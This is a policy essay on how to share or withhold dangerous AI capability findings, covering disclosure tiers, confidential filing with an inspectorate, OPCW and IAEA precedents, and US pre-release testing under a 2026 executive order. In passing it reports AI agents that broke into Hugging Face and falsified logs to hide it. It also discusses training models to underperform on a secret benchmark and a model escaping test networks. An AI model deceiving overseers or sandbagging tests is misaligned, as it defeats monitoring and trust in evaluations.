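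Biologists have more experience of withholding findings, and Lewis and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they left out the genetic sequence because nobody had a treatment, which severely limited the number of groups who could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the correction. The institute's 45% could be wrong too, perhaps because the simulated networks were too easy, and the mistake would last longer if fewer people could repeat the test.

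Secrecy can also leave well-meaning people unaware that their work is dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists published their discovery that adding one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, enabled it to kill vaccinated mice. The government judged publication safer partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the risk. Opponents thought the paper gave malicious people an idea without benefiting society. Others credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

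A third case divided virologists in 2011, when two teams made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Publishing the mutations might have helped someone create a dangerous strain, but withholding them would have made it harder to watch for the same changes in nature. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as an adversary too, so disclosure helps human bad actors and secrecy helps nature. The institute has a similar problem, because secrecy protects networks from criminals who lack the method but leaves them exposed to any who already have it.

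These objections count against blanket secrecy, but Lewis and colleagues don't propose blanket openness either. They think limited disclosure of the toxin sequence may have been better, because turning it into a weapon would have taken considerable sophistication. For mousepox, where the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox, they would require stronger reasons to disclose. They also consider how much a finding adds to what someone would need to cause harm. The part that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, even if it is only a practical skill. In the invented case, that part is the method.

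### Two ways of sorting findings

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on expert discussions held by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It proposes three tiers for sharing information from tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, general methods, example tasks, main findings and limitations. Tier 2 adds full threat models and detailed methods for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Tier 3 covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets, and is for those who must deal with the risk. Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard.

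The experts disagreed about elicitation methods, which the Forum calls "model enhancements". Many wanted them public. Other researchers need the methods to interpret and reproduce a score, but publishing them may draw attention to dangerous abilities. There was too little agreement for Tier 1, so the Forum put a general account of the methods in Tier 2 and suggested publishing only the hours of effort or a broad principle, such as the use of tools. The institute could say that its staff spent 600 hours and gave the model extra software. A checker could then see that they had tried hard, but an attacker could also learn roughly how much work the search takes.

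The Forum also lets the result change the tier for 8 of the 18 kinds of information it lists. For example, reports should normally name the model, but if the test has found an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, they should name it only if it is already public. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

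*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes disclosure levels for safety research in general. At L0, researchers publish their code, data and overall results. At L1, they publish with dangerous details removed. At L2, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, such as teams that will try to repeat the work. At L3, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk falls. Navaie aims to separate evidence from capability, as drug companies do when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug.

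The two schemes would treat the invented finding roughly as follows.

| Part | Frontier Model Forum | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Tier 1 | Public, even if the rest waits |
| Score | Tier 1, unless the result is too sensitive | L0 |
| Threat model | Tier 2, or mostly private if the threat is very severe | No fixed level |
| Method | General account in Tier 2, details there or private | L1 with details removed, or L2 |
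| Test items | Examples in Tier 1, private sets in Tier 3 | L2 if sensitive |
| Logs | Not listed; Tier 2 or 3, depending on content | L2 |

Navaie and the Frontier Model Forum broadly agree with each other and with the decision rule. The main difference is that Navaie requires a public record of every restriction, approved by a named committee, while the Forum does not, so outsiders may never learn that its Tier 3 material exists.

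Neither scheme was designed for an agreement between rivals. The Forum's Tier 3 includes government agencies only "when appropriate", and a trusted network would be unlikely to include a rival government. An agreement would have to guarantee the inspectorate access to every part of a finding, including the most dangerous, and set separate rules for what the inspectorate may pass on.

### What silence gives away

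If a project's result decides its sharing tier, outsiders can infer something about the result from the tier. Suppose one project in ten finds something dangerous. The institute withholds those findings and publishes every safe result in full, except for the 5% it drops for ordinary reasons such as staff leaving. Among 1,000 projects, 100 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones go unpublished. An outsider who notices that a project is unpublished can estimate a 69% chance that it found something dangerous, up from 10%.

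Economists call the general form of this effect "unravelling". Sellers with good products disclose their quality, so buyers suspect those who don't. This pushes the better of the silent sellers to disclose too, until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews evidence that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't, and AI developers can choose which test results to include in the documents they publish about a model. Unravelling can also be incomplete in theory. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the cost of disclosure varies at random, so silence need not mean bad news. Whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists, the equilibrium with complete unravelling fails a standard test of whether it would hold up.

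If the institute left half of its safe results unpublished for ordinary reasons, its silence about a result would raise an outsider's estimate that the result was dangerous only from 10% to 18%. But an intelligence service can combine silence with other signs, such as a new security door or a sudden visit from the developer.

Confidential reports can reveal a finding in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The developer decides what to include. If the developer sends such a message only in that case, anyone who learns of the message knows the result without reading it.

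Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression also applies here. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether to release a finding reveals to malicious people which approach experts fear. Navaie thinks that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale lets others audit the decision without defeating the restriction. This works only if the idea itself is safe to reveal and the danger is in the details.

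### Would a fixed report format stop the leak?

One remedy is for every exempt project to publish the same items on the same schedule, whatever it finds. For dangerous-capability evaluations, these might be the model, the kind of test, the number of tasks, the best score, the hours spent on elicitation and a standard statement that the inspectorate holds the method, tasks and logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, who would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A regular date prevents the timing of a report from revealing anything, but a statement that a removal affected the conclusions could still point to a dangerous result.

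If every report omits the method, readers can't infer anything about the result from the omission. They can still learn something about the result from the score, so the format protects only the parts it always leaves out. Omitting the score from every report would hide the result too, but the public would learn little more than that a test took place.

A uniform policy would also make the institute withhold the methods behind safe results, which outsiders most need to examine because a low score is reassuring only if the staff tried hard to raise it. If nine of ten projects find nothing dangerous and each of their methods is worth $0.5 million to other scientists, withholding all nine loses $4.5 million of value. Doing so would conceal that the tenth project found something, but on the earlier figures publishing that fact would cause only $0.4 million of expected harm. For network intrusion,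 the institute should therefore publish the score every time, release the safe methods, and accept that this reveals when a project has found something dangerous.

The answer changes when just knowing that a finding exists is dangerous. In biology, the harm could be 100 times as great, and defenders might have no vaccine to prepare. Revealing that a finding exists could then cause $40 million of expected harm, far more than the cost of uniform secrecy.

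The inspectorate should make this choice when an institute declares a project, because a later choice would depend on the result and so reveal it. Lewis and colleagues likewise advise scientists to anticipate hazards before they start work. The format would then depend on the kind of test, which is already in the declaration, so an outsider would learn nothing new from it. A rival may still guess the finding from what other people do, for example if the developer changes its safeguards a week after the institute's visit.

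## Reporting findings in confidence to an inspectorate

The invented institute may have to show the inspectorate, in confidence, the parts of its finding that it withholds from the public. The agreement needs rules on what the institute files and how soon, where the material is kept, who may read or copy it, and what the inspectorate may tell other governments.

### How the chemical weapons inspectorate keeps secrets

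The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules on most of this. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the principles, and its policy on confidentiality (OPCW, 2017) sets out the procedures. A government assigns the information it supplies to one of three levels. Information is "restricted" if a leak would harm the convention or the interests of a government or company, "protected" if a leak could do substantial damage, and "highly protected" if it would do serious damage. If a government shows an inspector something sensitive without naming a level, the inspector must treat it as highly protected.

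A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must guard it. Under a separate need-to-know rule, employees may see a document only if a task requires it, whatever their seniority. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, has the final say on who needs to know. The OPCW must tell a country's government at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about that country, which gives the government time to object.

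The OPCW records who opens each file and when. Employees need a senior colleague's recorded consent or a standing order to copy a highly protected document, and staff number every copy. The most sensitive papers, such as site plans and photographs, can stay locked up at the inspected site, where inspectors read them during visits. Inspectors may not record sensitive details unrelated to the Chemical Weapons Convention. If every other precaution fails, their equipment can stay behind so that no secret leaves with it.

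Other governments routinely receive each country's declarations and general reports on inspection results, which they need to judge compliance. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff must make it less sensitive before sending it out, if necessary. A government may not mark information as confidential to hide a violation. It also cannot keep a fact out of the inspectors' preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant after consulting the government. Confidential information may be shared outside the OPCW and its member governments only if the country concerned consents or the members' governing bodies approve.

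When a government alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and should report on progress if the inquiry takes longer than three months. He can discipline staff and withhold financial benefits from former staff. After a serious breach, he can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. Disputes between a government and the OPCW go to a Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its employees, so a country that loses a secret cannot claim damages from it.

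These rules protect a country's secrets from everyone else, but an AI agreement also needs to stop a government from releasing its own dangerous methods. A government can have the OPCW lower the classification of information it supplied, and it can consent to the release of information about itself. If the institute's government released the elicitation method in this way, criminals could use it against networks anywhere. An AI agreement should therefore set a minimum classification level for methods that raise a dangerous ability, and no single government should be able to lower that level.

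### The Libyan bomb designs

Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in late 2003 and turned out to have drawings and instructions for building a bomb. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the inspections that followed, in which he took part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could trace uranium and had centrifuge experts, but it had few people who understood weapons. Its member states agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-weapon states, should deal with the weapon on their own. The inspectors viewed the designs, then used what they learned to look for the equipment Libya would have needed to build the bomb.

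Under this arrangement, the inspectors who saw the designs came from countries whose governments already knew how to build better bombs, so an inspector who passed the designs to his own government would have told it little. According to The Washington Times (2008), China had given the technology to Pakistan in the 1980s, and the designs were primitive and incomplete, though they explained how to develop a nuclear device. The documents ended up in a vault at the US Energy Department's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so an international inspectorate can check a dangerous document without storing it.

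Safe readers are harder to identify for the institute's finding, because no government is known to have the method already. A government that had it would be the safest source of inspectors, but would be unlikely to admit having it.

The Libyan case also shows the limits of securing one set of papers. According to a Reuters report on the IAEA's later findings, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat in 2008, the network that supplied Libya had also smuggled weapon blueprints to Iran and North Korea. Libya's dealings with the smugglers went back to 1984, a decade earlier than it had acknowledged, and it had obtained more sophisticated design information than outsiders had known. Libya's first account was incomplete even though its government was cooperating by then, so inspectors should be able to reopen a file after accepting it.

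### What AI developers file now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and officials must keep what they receive confidential. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model's risks. These duties apply to developers, so an independent institute that tests someone else's model would have nothing to report. Breaking into a simulated network would not count as a serious incident either, since it harms nobody.

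Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states require incident reports, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to find and fix safety problems, but they have no duty or deadline for telling regulators. A new federal "Superintelligence Force" is designing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it has no power to impose them. Companies share test results with government testers under agreements that are also voluntary. China's internet regulator has recently required safety tests and measures to make models traceable, but several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and no central body specialises in its safety.

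Governments therefore have few findings to exchange. The international network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, has run joint tests of models and published what it learned about testing methods. It has no power to demand findings, and China was not among its founding members.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is still mostly a plan. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the channel. The leaders then met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

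VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during research.

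Under Sisson's division, the institute might have to use the channel if its model escaped the simulated networks and attacked real ones. It would have no reason to use the channel for the 45% score, because nothing has gone wrong. The channel could make an accident less likely to be mistaken for an attack, but an agreement would still need a separate way to report findings.

### How many people should read a file

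Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, and that the readers' chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n readers is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Readers | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 77.9% |

Using the earlier invented figures, publishing the institute's method would cause $19 million of expected harm. If a leak is as bad as publication, letting 5 people read the method for one year causes about $0.9 million of expected harm, and letting 50 people read it causes $7.5 million. The first reader adds $190,000 and each later one slightly less. The inspectorate can therefore ask whether each proposed reader's contribution to the check is worth about that much.

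If all 11 of the institute's people know the method, the chance of a leak within a year is already 10.5% before any inspector learns it. Telling two inspectors would raise it to 12.2%. Sharing the file with governments would add far more risk. *Article III* of the treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the inspectorate's Executive Council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If each government let two officials read the file, the chance of a leak from those 30 readers alone would be 26% within a year.

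The 1% is invented, and the independence assumption leaves out several factors, such as equipment that readers often share. If they all use one server, and thieves have a 3% chance of breaking into it each year, the risk with 5 readers rises from 4.9% to 7.8%. With 50 readers it rises only from 39.5% to 41.3%. A secure server therefore reduces the risk more for a small group than for a large one.

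Shared weaknesses can also make the formula too pessimistic. If the 1% comes entirely from a software flaw that exposes every reader at once, 50 readers are no riskier than one. But readers also differ, and a spy will look for the weakest. If one of five readers is deep in debt and has a 20% chance of selling the file, the group's risk is 23%. Vetting that person would reduce the risk more than removing the other four. Each reader's 1% risk may also rise as the group grows, since a leaker is harder to identify among 50 people than among five.

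### A filing for the invented institute

Institutes need a way to report findings quickly without revealing that they have something to report. Every institute that runs dangerous-capability evaluations could send the inspectorate an encrypted message of the same length each Friday. Most messages would report no change. The institute's message would report the jump to 45%, but a rival watching the traffic couldn't tell it from the others. The full file would be due on the project's declared closing date, whatever the result. Inspectors would visit after every such project or a random sample of them, and also whenever a finding needs checking, so a visit would reveal little.

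The file itself could follow the OPCW's practice of leaving the most sensitive papers on site.

| Part | Where it stays | Who reads it | What other governments learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and score | Inspectorate | Anyone, once published | Everything |
| Threat model | Inspectorate, in numbered copies | Three analysts | That the inspectorate holds it |
| Method | Institute | Two inspectors, only if other records leave doubt | Whether it retrained the model |
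| Tasks | Institute | One network specialist, who reads a sample | Their number and classes |
| Logs | Institute, with a summary at the inspectorate | Two inspectors | Computing used, and whether it stayed within the limit |

In many cases, inspectors could use the hardware records and the log summary, which leaves out the transcripts, to check whether the staff retrained the model without having to read the method.

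*Article X* of the website's draft contains a looser version of these rules. The inspectorate must take precautions to protect industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors sent to a suspected site may give the Executive Council only information relevant to the treaty. The article makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity, but it has no classification levels, no need-to-know rule and no penalty for inspectors who reveal a dangerous method.

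### Theft, spying and neglect

If 40 institutes file their methods with the inspectorate, a thief needs only one break-in to get all 40. Even experienced organisations face this risk. Kelley concludes that the security of nuclear inspections needs to improve to the standard of classified work, and in 2008 Reuters described an IAEA report on Libya that was supposed to be confidential. Access records like the OPCW's would help trace a thief, but according to VOA, the nearly 700 AI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. An inspectorate should therefore keep its access records on a separate system where entries can be added but not changed. Leaving methods at the institutes limits what one theft can yield, although a small institute may guard its own copy badly.

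An inspector may also be working for his own government. The annex forbids OPCW staff to pass what they learn to any state, even after they leave, and their individual secrecy agreements last for five years after their employment ends. But even if a rule prevents copying, an inspector might remember a prompting method after reading it once, though he could hardly memorise the logs of 2,000 attempts. On-site reading therefore protects the logs much better than the method.

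Employing only inspectors from countries without intrusion programmes would reduce the temptation to take a method home, but the IAEA had to turn to nuclear-weapon states because expertise was so scarce elsewhere. Pairing an American with a Chinese inspector would let each watch the other, but it would also show the method to nationals of both countries. For network intrusion, it seems better to restrict inspectors to a few fixed questions, such as whether the staff retrained the model or used the method on a real network, and to let them see the method only when records cannot answer those questions. If an inspector takes the method home, the inspectorate may never find out, since a government that starts using it could have devised it independently.

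Confidential filing can also fail if nobody acts on the findings. An inspectorate checks compliance, and the institute has complied, so officials could correctly close the file while the developer keeps selling the model without stronger safeguards. The OPCW's consent rule would make this worse, because the institute's government could stop the inspectorate from warning network operators outside the member governments. An AI agreement should require the inspectorate to warn the people who can fix the problem, without revealing the method.

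An inspectorate needs staff and money to read the findings it receives. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US government's main AI testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models last year, so the centre's budget comes to about $250,000 per model, even if it spends nothing on reading other people's findings.

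Inspectorates can also lose powers by not using them. The IAEA has the right to demand a special inspection when its normal ones leave doubts, but by Kelley's count it has used this right only twice in some 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. He thinks the agency has in practice forfeited the right because it fears a confrontation with the state concerned. An AI inspectorate that sets aside awkward findings for a few years could find it just as hard to start acting on them.

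An employee who sees a warning ignored might go to a government instead. *Article X* protects people who report violations of the treaty or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and it cancels any contract that would silence them. A neglected finding about network intrusion fits neither category, so an employee who reported it would not be protected. The agreement should extend this protection to anyone who tells an authorised official that the inspectorate has failed to act on a filing.

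Deadlines would make neglect easier to see. The inspectorate could have 14 days to name an officer responsible for each filing, and 60 days to warn someone, ask for more information or record why it is doing neither. Each year it could publish how many filings it received and how many it left unanswered after 60 days. These totals would reveal nothing about any single finding if the numbers are large enough.

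## Government testing agreements with AI developers

The existing practice closest to a confidential filing is an agreement that lets government staff test an AI company's model before its public release. The company shares something valuable and the testers may find something dangerous, so the two sides need rules on who else is told. The United States and Britain both have such agreements. Both governments published some of their findings until June 2026, when the American testers stopped.

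### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

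The agreements allowed developers to give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so that testers could measure what the models could do rather than how often they refused. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, where staff could use intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attacks without sharing it with the developer.

These are much the same powers an inspectorate would want, but CAISI had them only because companies consented. No law required a company to supply a model or act on the results.

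CAISI was the main government body that tested models before release and published information on their abilities and relative performance, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. As a civilian agency, it could also share findings with other researchers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump changed this system on 2 June 2026 with an order on AI and security. The order covers models that are good at cyberattacks and sets up a four-step procedure.

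1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability to attack computer systems. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that has joined the scheme asks the government whether its model has reached that level, and the director of the NSA decides.
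3. If it has, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets the model.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get the model early so that they can prepare their defences.

The agencies had 60 days to write the benchmark and a "voluntary framework" containing the rest of the rules. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role, and the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences for AI models.

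Whether a model is "covered" depends on how hard the testers try as well as on the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 30% on a benchmark like the invented institute's 200 tasks. Testers using the old method would score the model at 10%, and the developer could release it at once. Testers using the new method would score it at 45%, and the government would get its 30 days. Because the benchmark is secret, an outsider who learns that a model is not covered cannot tell whether the model is weak or the testers used a poor method.

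Developers also had reason to doubt that the scheme would leave them free to decline an invitation. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic under export-control powers, and within 90 minutes the company had suspended public access to two of its models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit discussed below. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy says no one had ever used that authority to control access to an AI model.

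### CAISI stops publishing

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Hindustan Times. The same people said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, but the public lost access to the results.

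The story describes a dispute over who should do the testing as much as over secrecy. Some officials resented Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. The story reports no official saying that a CAISI publication had helped an attacker.

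The halt began as a temporary measure, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing five months later, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and less than the $15 million Lee and Hedlin report.

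Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would find it hard to notice that findings had been altered or muted.

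### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

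Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It wanted the text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants, how officials choose who gets early access, and the legal authority for all of this. It did not ask for the benchmark or the level at which a model becomes covered, which it accepted were classified. It sued four agencies on 1 September. A group of AI policy advocates made a similar request to the president in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

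The White House science office released the first records in mid-September, blacking out nearly all of the 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The parties then narrowed the request to four kinds of record, and the government agreed to a schedule for handling it.

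On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages in total) covered by the narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details from the government's letter and index.

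| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

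The government says it drew the names of trusted partners from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence, which is a believable reason to withhold the names. Its case for withholding the framework is harder to follow. The national-security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may qualify. But according to the letter, no part of any record can be separated out and released, so this exemption or one of the others must cover all seven pages. A judge can examine the records in private to test such a claim, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on this one.

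Protect Democracy says the government has shared the framework with a select group of companies, which therefore know more about it than the public does. A company that competes with one of the trusted partners can't find out why officials chose its rival, and Congress can't easily oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen.

Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to the attack on Hugging Face. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published an analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. The comparison has limits, since explaining a past attack differs from revealing how a government tests for the next one. But it shows that a company and its outside evaluators can quickly publish a detailed account of a serious cyber incident when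 the company agrees to it.

### Developments since the refusal

Congress may be the most likely source of the next information to reach the public. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, Democratic-led committees will be able to issue subpoenas and may obtain documents that a records request could not. A bipartisan group of House members has also formed an AI safety caucus that intends to look into the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response. The framework may still go unpublished, because committees can read documents in private.

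The administration has turned to the companies' own controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, started work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. In December it met companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that January date, the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review whether they are keeping to the accord.

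These auditors would give companies an additional check, but the companies choose and pay them, and the announced schedule has no date for publishing their findings. AP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can also limit or end the access of the private evaluators they have promoted. A government tester does not depend on the developer for its budget, which is one reason to want public reports from CAISI as well as private audits.

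### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models in cooperation with their developers, and it still publishes results. In April and May 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a version of the Anthropic model whose hacking ability helped push the White House towards its June order. The reports gave results from tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems and described the kinds of test in general terms, but left out the test items and full logs of successful attacks. Applying the decision rule to the invented institute's finding led to much the same approach.

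The British arrangement shows that a government can publish useful results about a dangerous model without publishing its tests. It gives less evidence about whether the government withholds the right things, because outsiders can't see what was left out. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute requires it to report on every model it tests. If it tested ten models and published eight reports, readers could draw conclusions about the other two, as they could from the invented institute's silence. British ministers could also stop the reports, much as American officials did.

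### Should the benchmark be secret?

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The tasks could also help attackers plan, since they would show which attacks most worry the NSA.

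Developers could also game a public benchmark by aiming for low scores, since under the order a covered model reaches customers later. A developer who knew the tasks and the threshold could train a model to fail just enough of them to avoid being covered, without reducing its real ability. Keeping the benchmark secret makes this harder, but a company that submits several models and learns whether the NSA designated each one can still estimate the threshold.

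All of these reasons apply to the tasks and most apply to the exact level, but none applies to the rules about who may ask for a decision, how long the government has, how it picks trusted partners or what a company can do if it disagrees. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. That is true of the tests but does not explain why the seven-page framework is secret.

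The critics' main objection is that errors could go uncaught. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside party has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and a civilian agency would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

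How much a second assessor helps depends on what it checks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the NSA misses one dangerous model in ten. Half of these misses come from staff mistakes in running the tests, and half from a gap in the benchmark, such as a type of attack that nobody thought to include. A second team that reran the same benchmark would catch nearly all the models missed through staff mistakes but none of those missed through the gap, so the government would still miss about one dangerous model in 20. A second team that was equally good, wrote its own tests and made unrelated mistakes would cut the figure to about one in 100. Liu's proposal is valuable mainly because the research centres would examine the standard as well as the results.

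These centres are less independent of the government than of the companies. They already work with the agencies that the order puts in charge, which Liu counts as an advantage, but this also gives them a reason not to embarrass those agencies. They could catch an honest technical error, but they would be a weaker check on an official who designated a model, or declined to, for political reasons.

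Hickok objects more broadly that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She compares it with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets courts, journalists and independent experts examine decisions. The comparison is fair for the procedure but weaker for the tests, because publishing AI test tasks could reveal how to cause harm in a way that publishing drug approval criteria does not. A workable compromise might keep current tasks secret and publish old ones once defenders have dealt with the weaknesses they involve. Outsiders could then judge the benchmark's quality, though a year or two late.

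### What an international inspectorate can take from this

CAISI and its British counterpart check companies on behalf of a government. Their interests differ from the companies', because a company may want to release a dangerous model and the government has its own reasons to find out. In an agreement between countries, the government might be the one cheating. If the United States certified that the hypothetical institute was doing only defensive work, China would be relying on a statement from the government it suspects. The same testers would therefore no longer be an independent check, even with the same skill and equipment.

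The choice of certifying agency also matters. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as helping to protect American ones. If the institute showed it the new elicitation method, the agency could use the method on other countries' computers, and a rival government would assume that it had. Hickok, thinking mostly of buyers in friendly countries, expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Americans would presumably also distrust certificates from China's intelligence services.

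Domestic arrangements also work partly because people have remedies when they fail. Protect Democracy could sue, a judge can read the records, and voters have just changed the majority in Congress. Even so, the public still has not seen the seven-page framework. A foreign government has none of these remedies, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it is unclear whether the framework even prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

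The working methods would suit an inspectorate better than the certificates would. It could ask for models with reduced safeguards, set a fixed period for tests before release, and examine the most sensitive material in secure rooms, as the American testers have arranged to do. Staff from rival countries would have to run the tests together or each bring their own tasks, so that neither side depended on the other's benchmark. Tests that reveal only whether a model passes may eventually make this easier.

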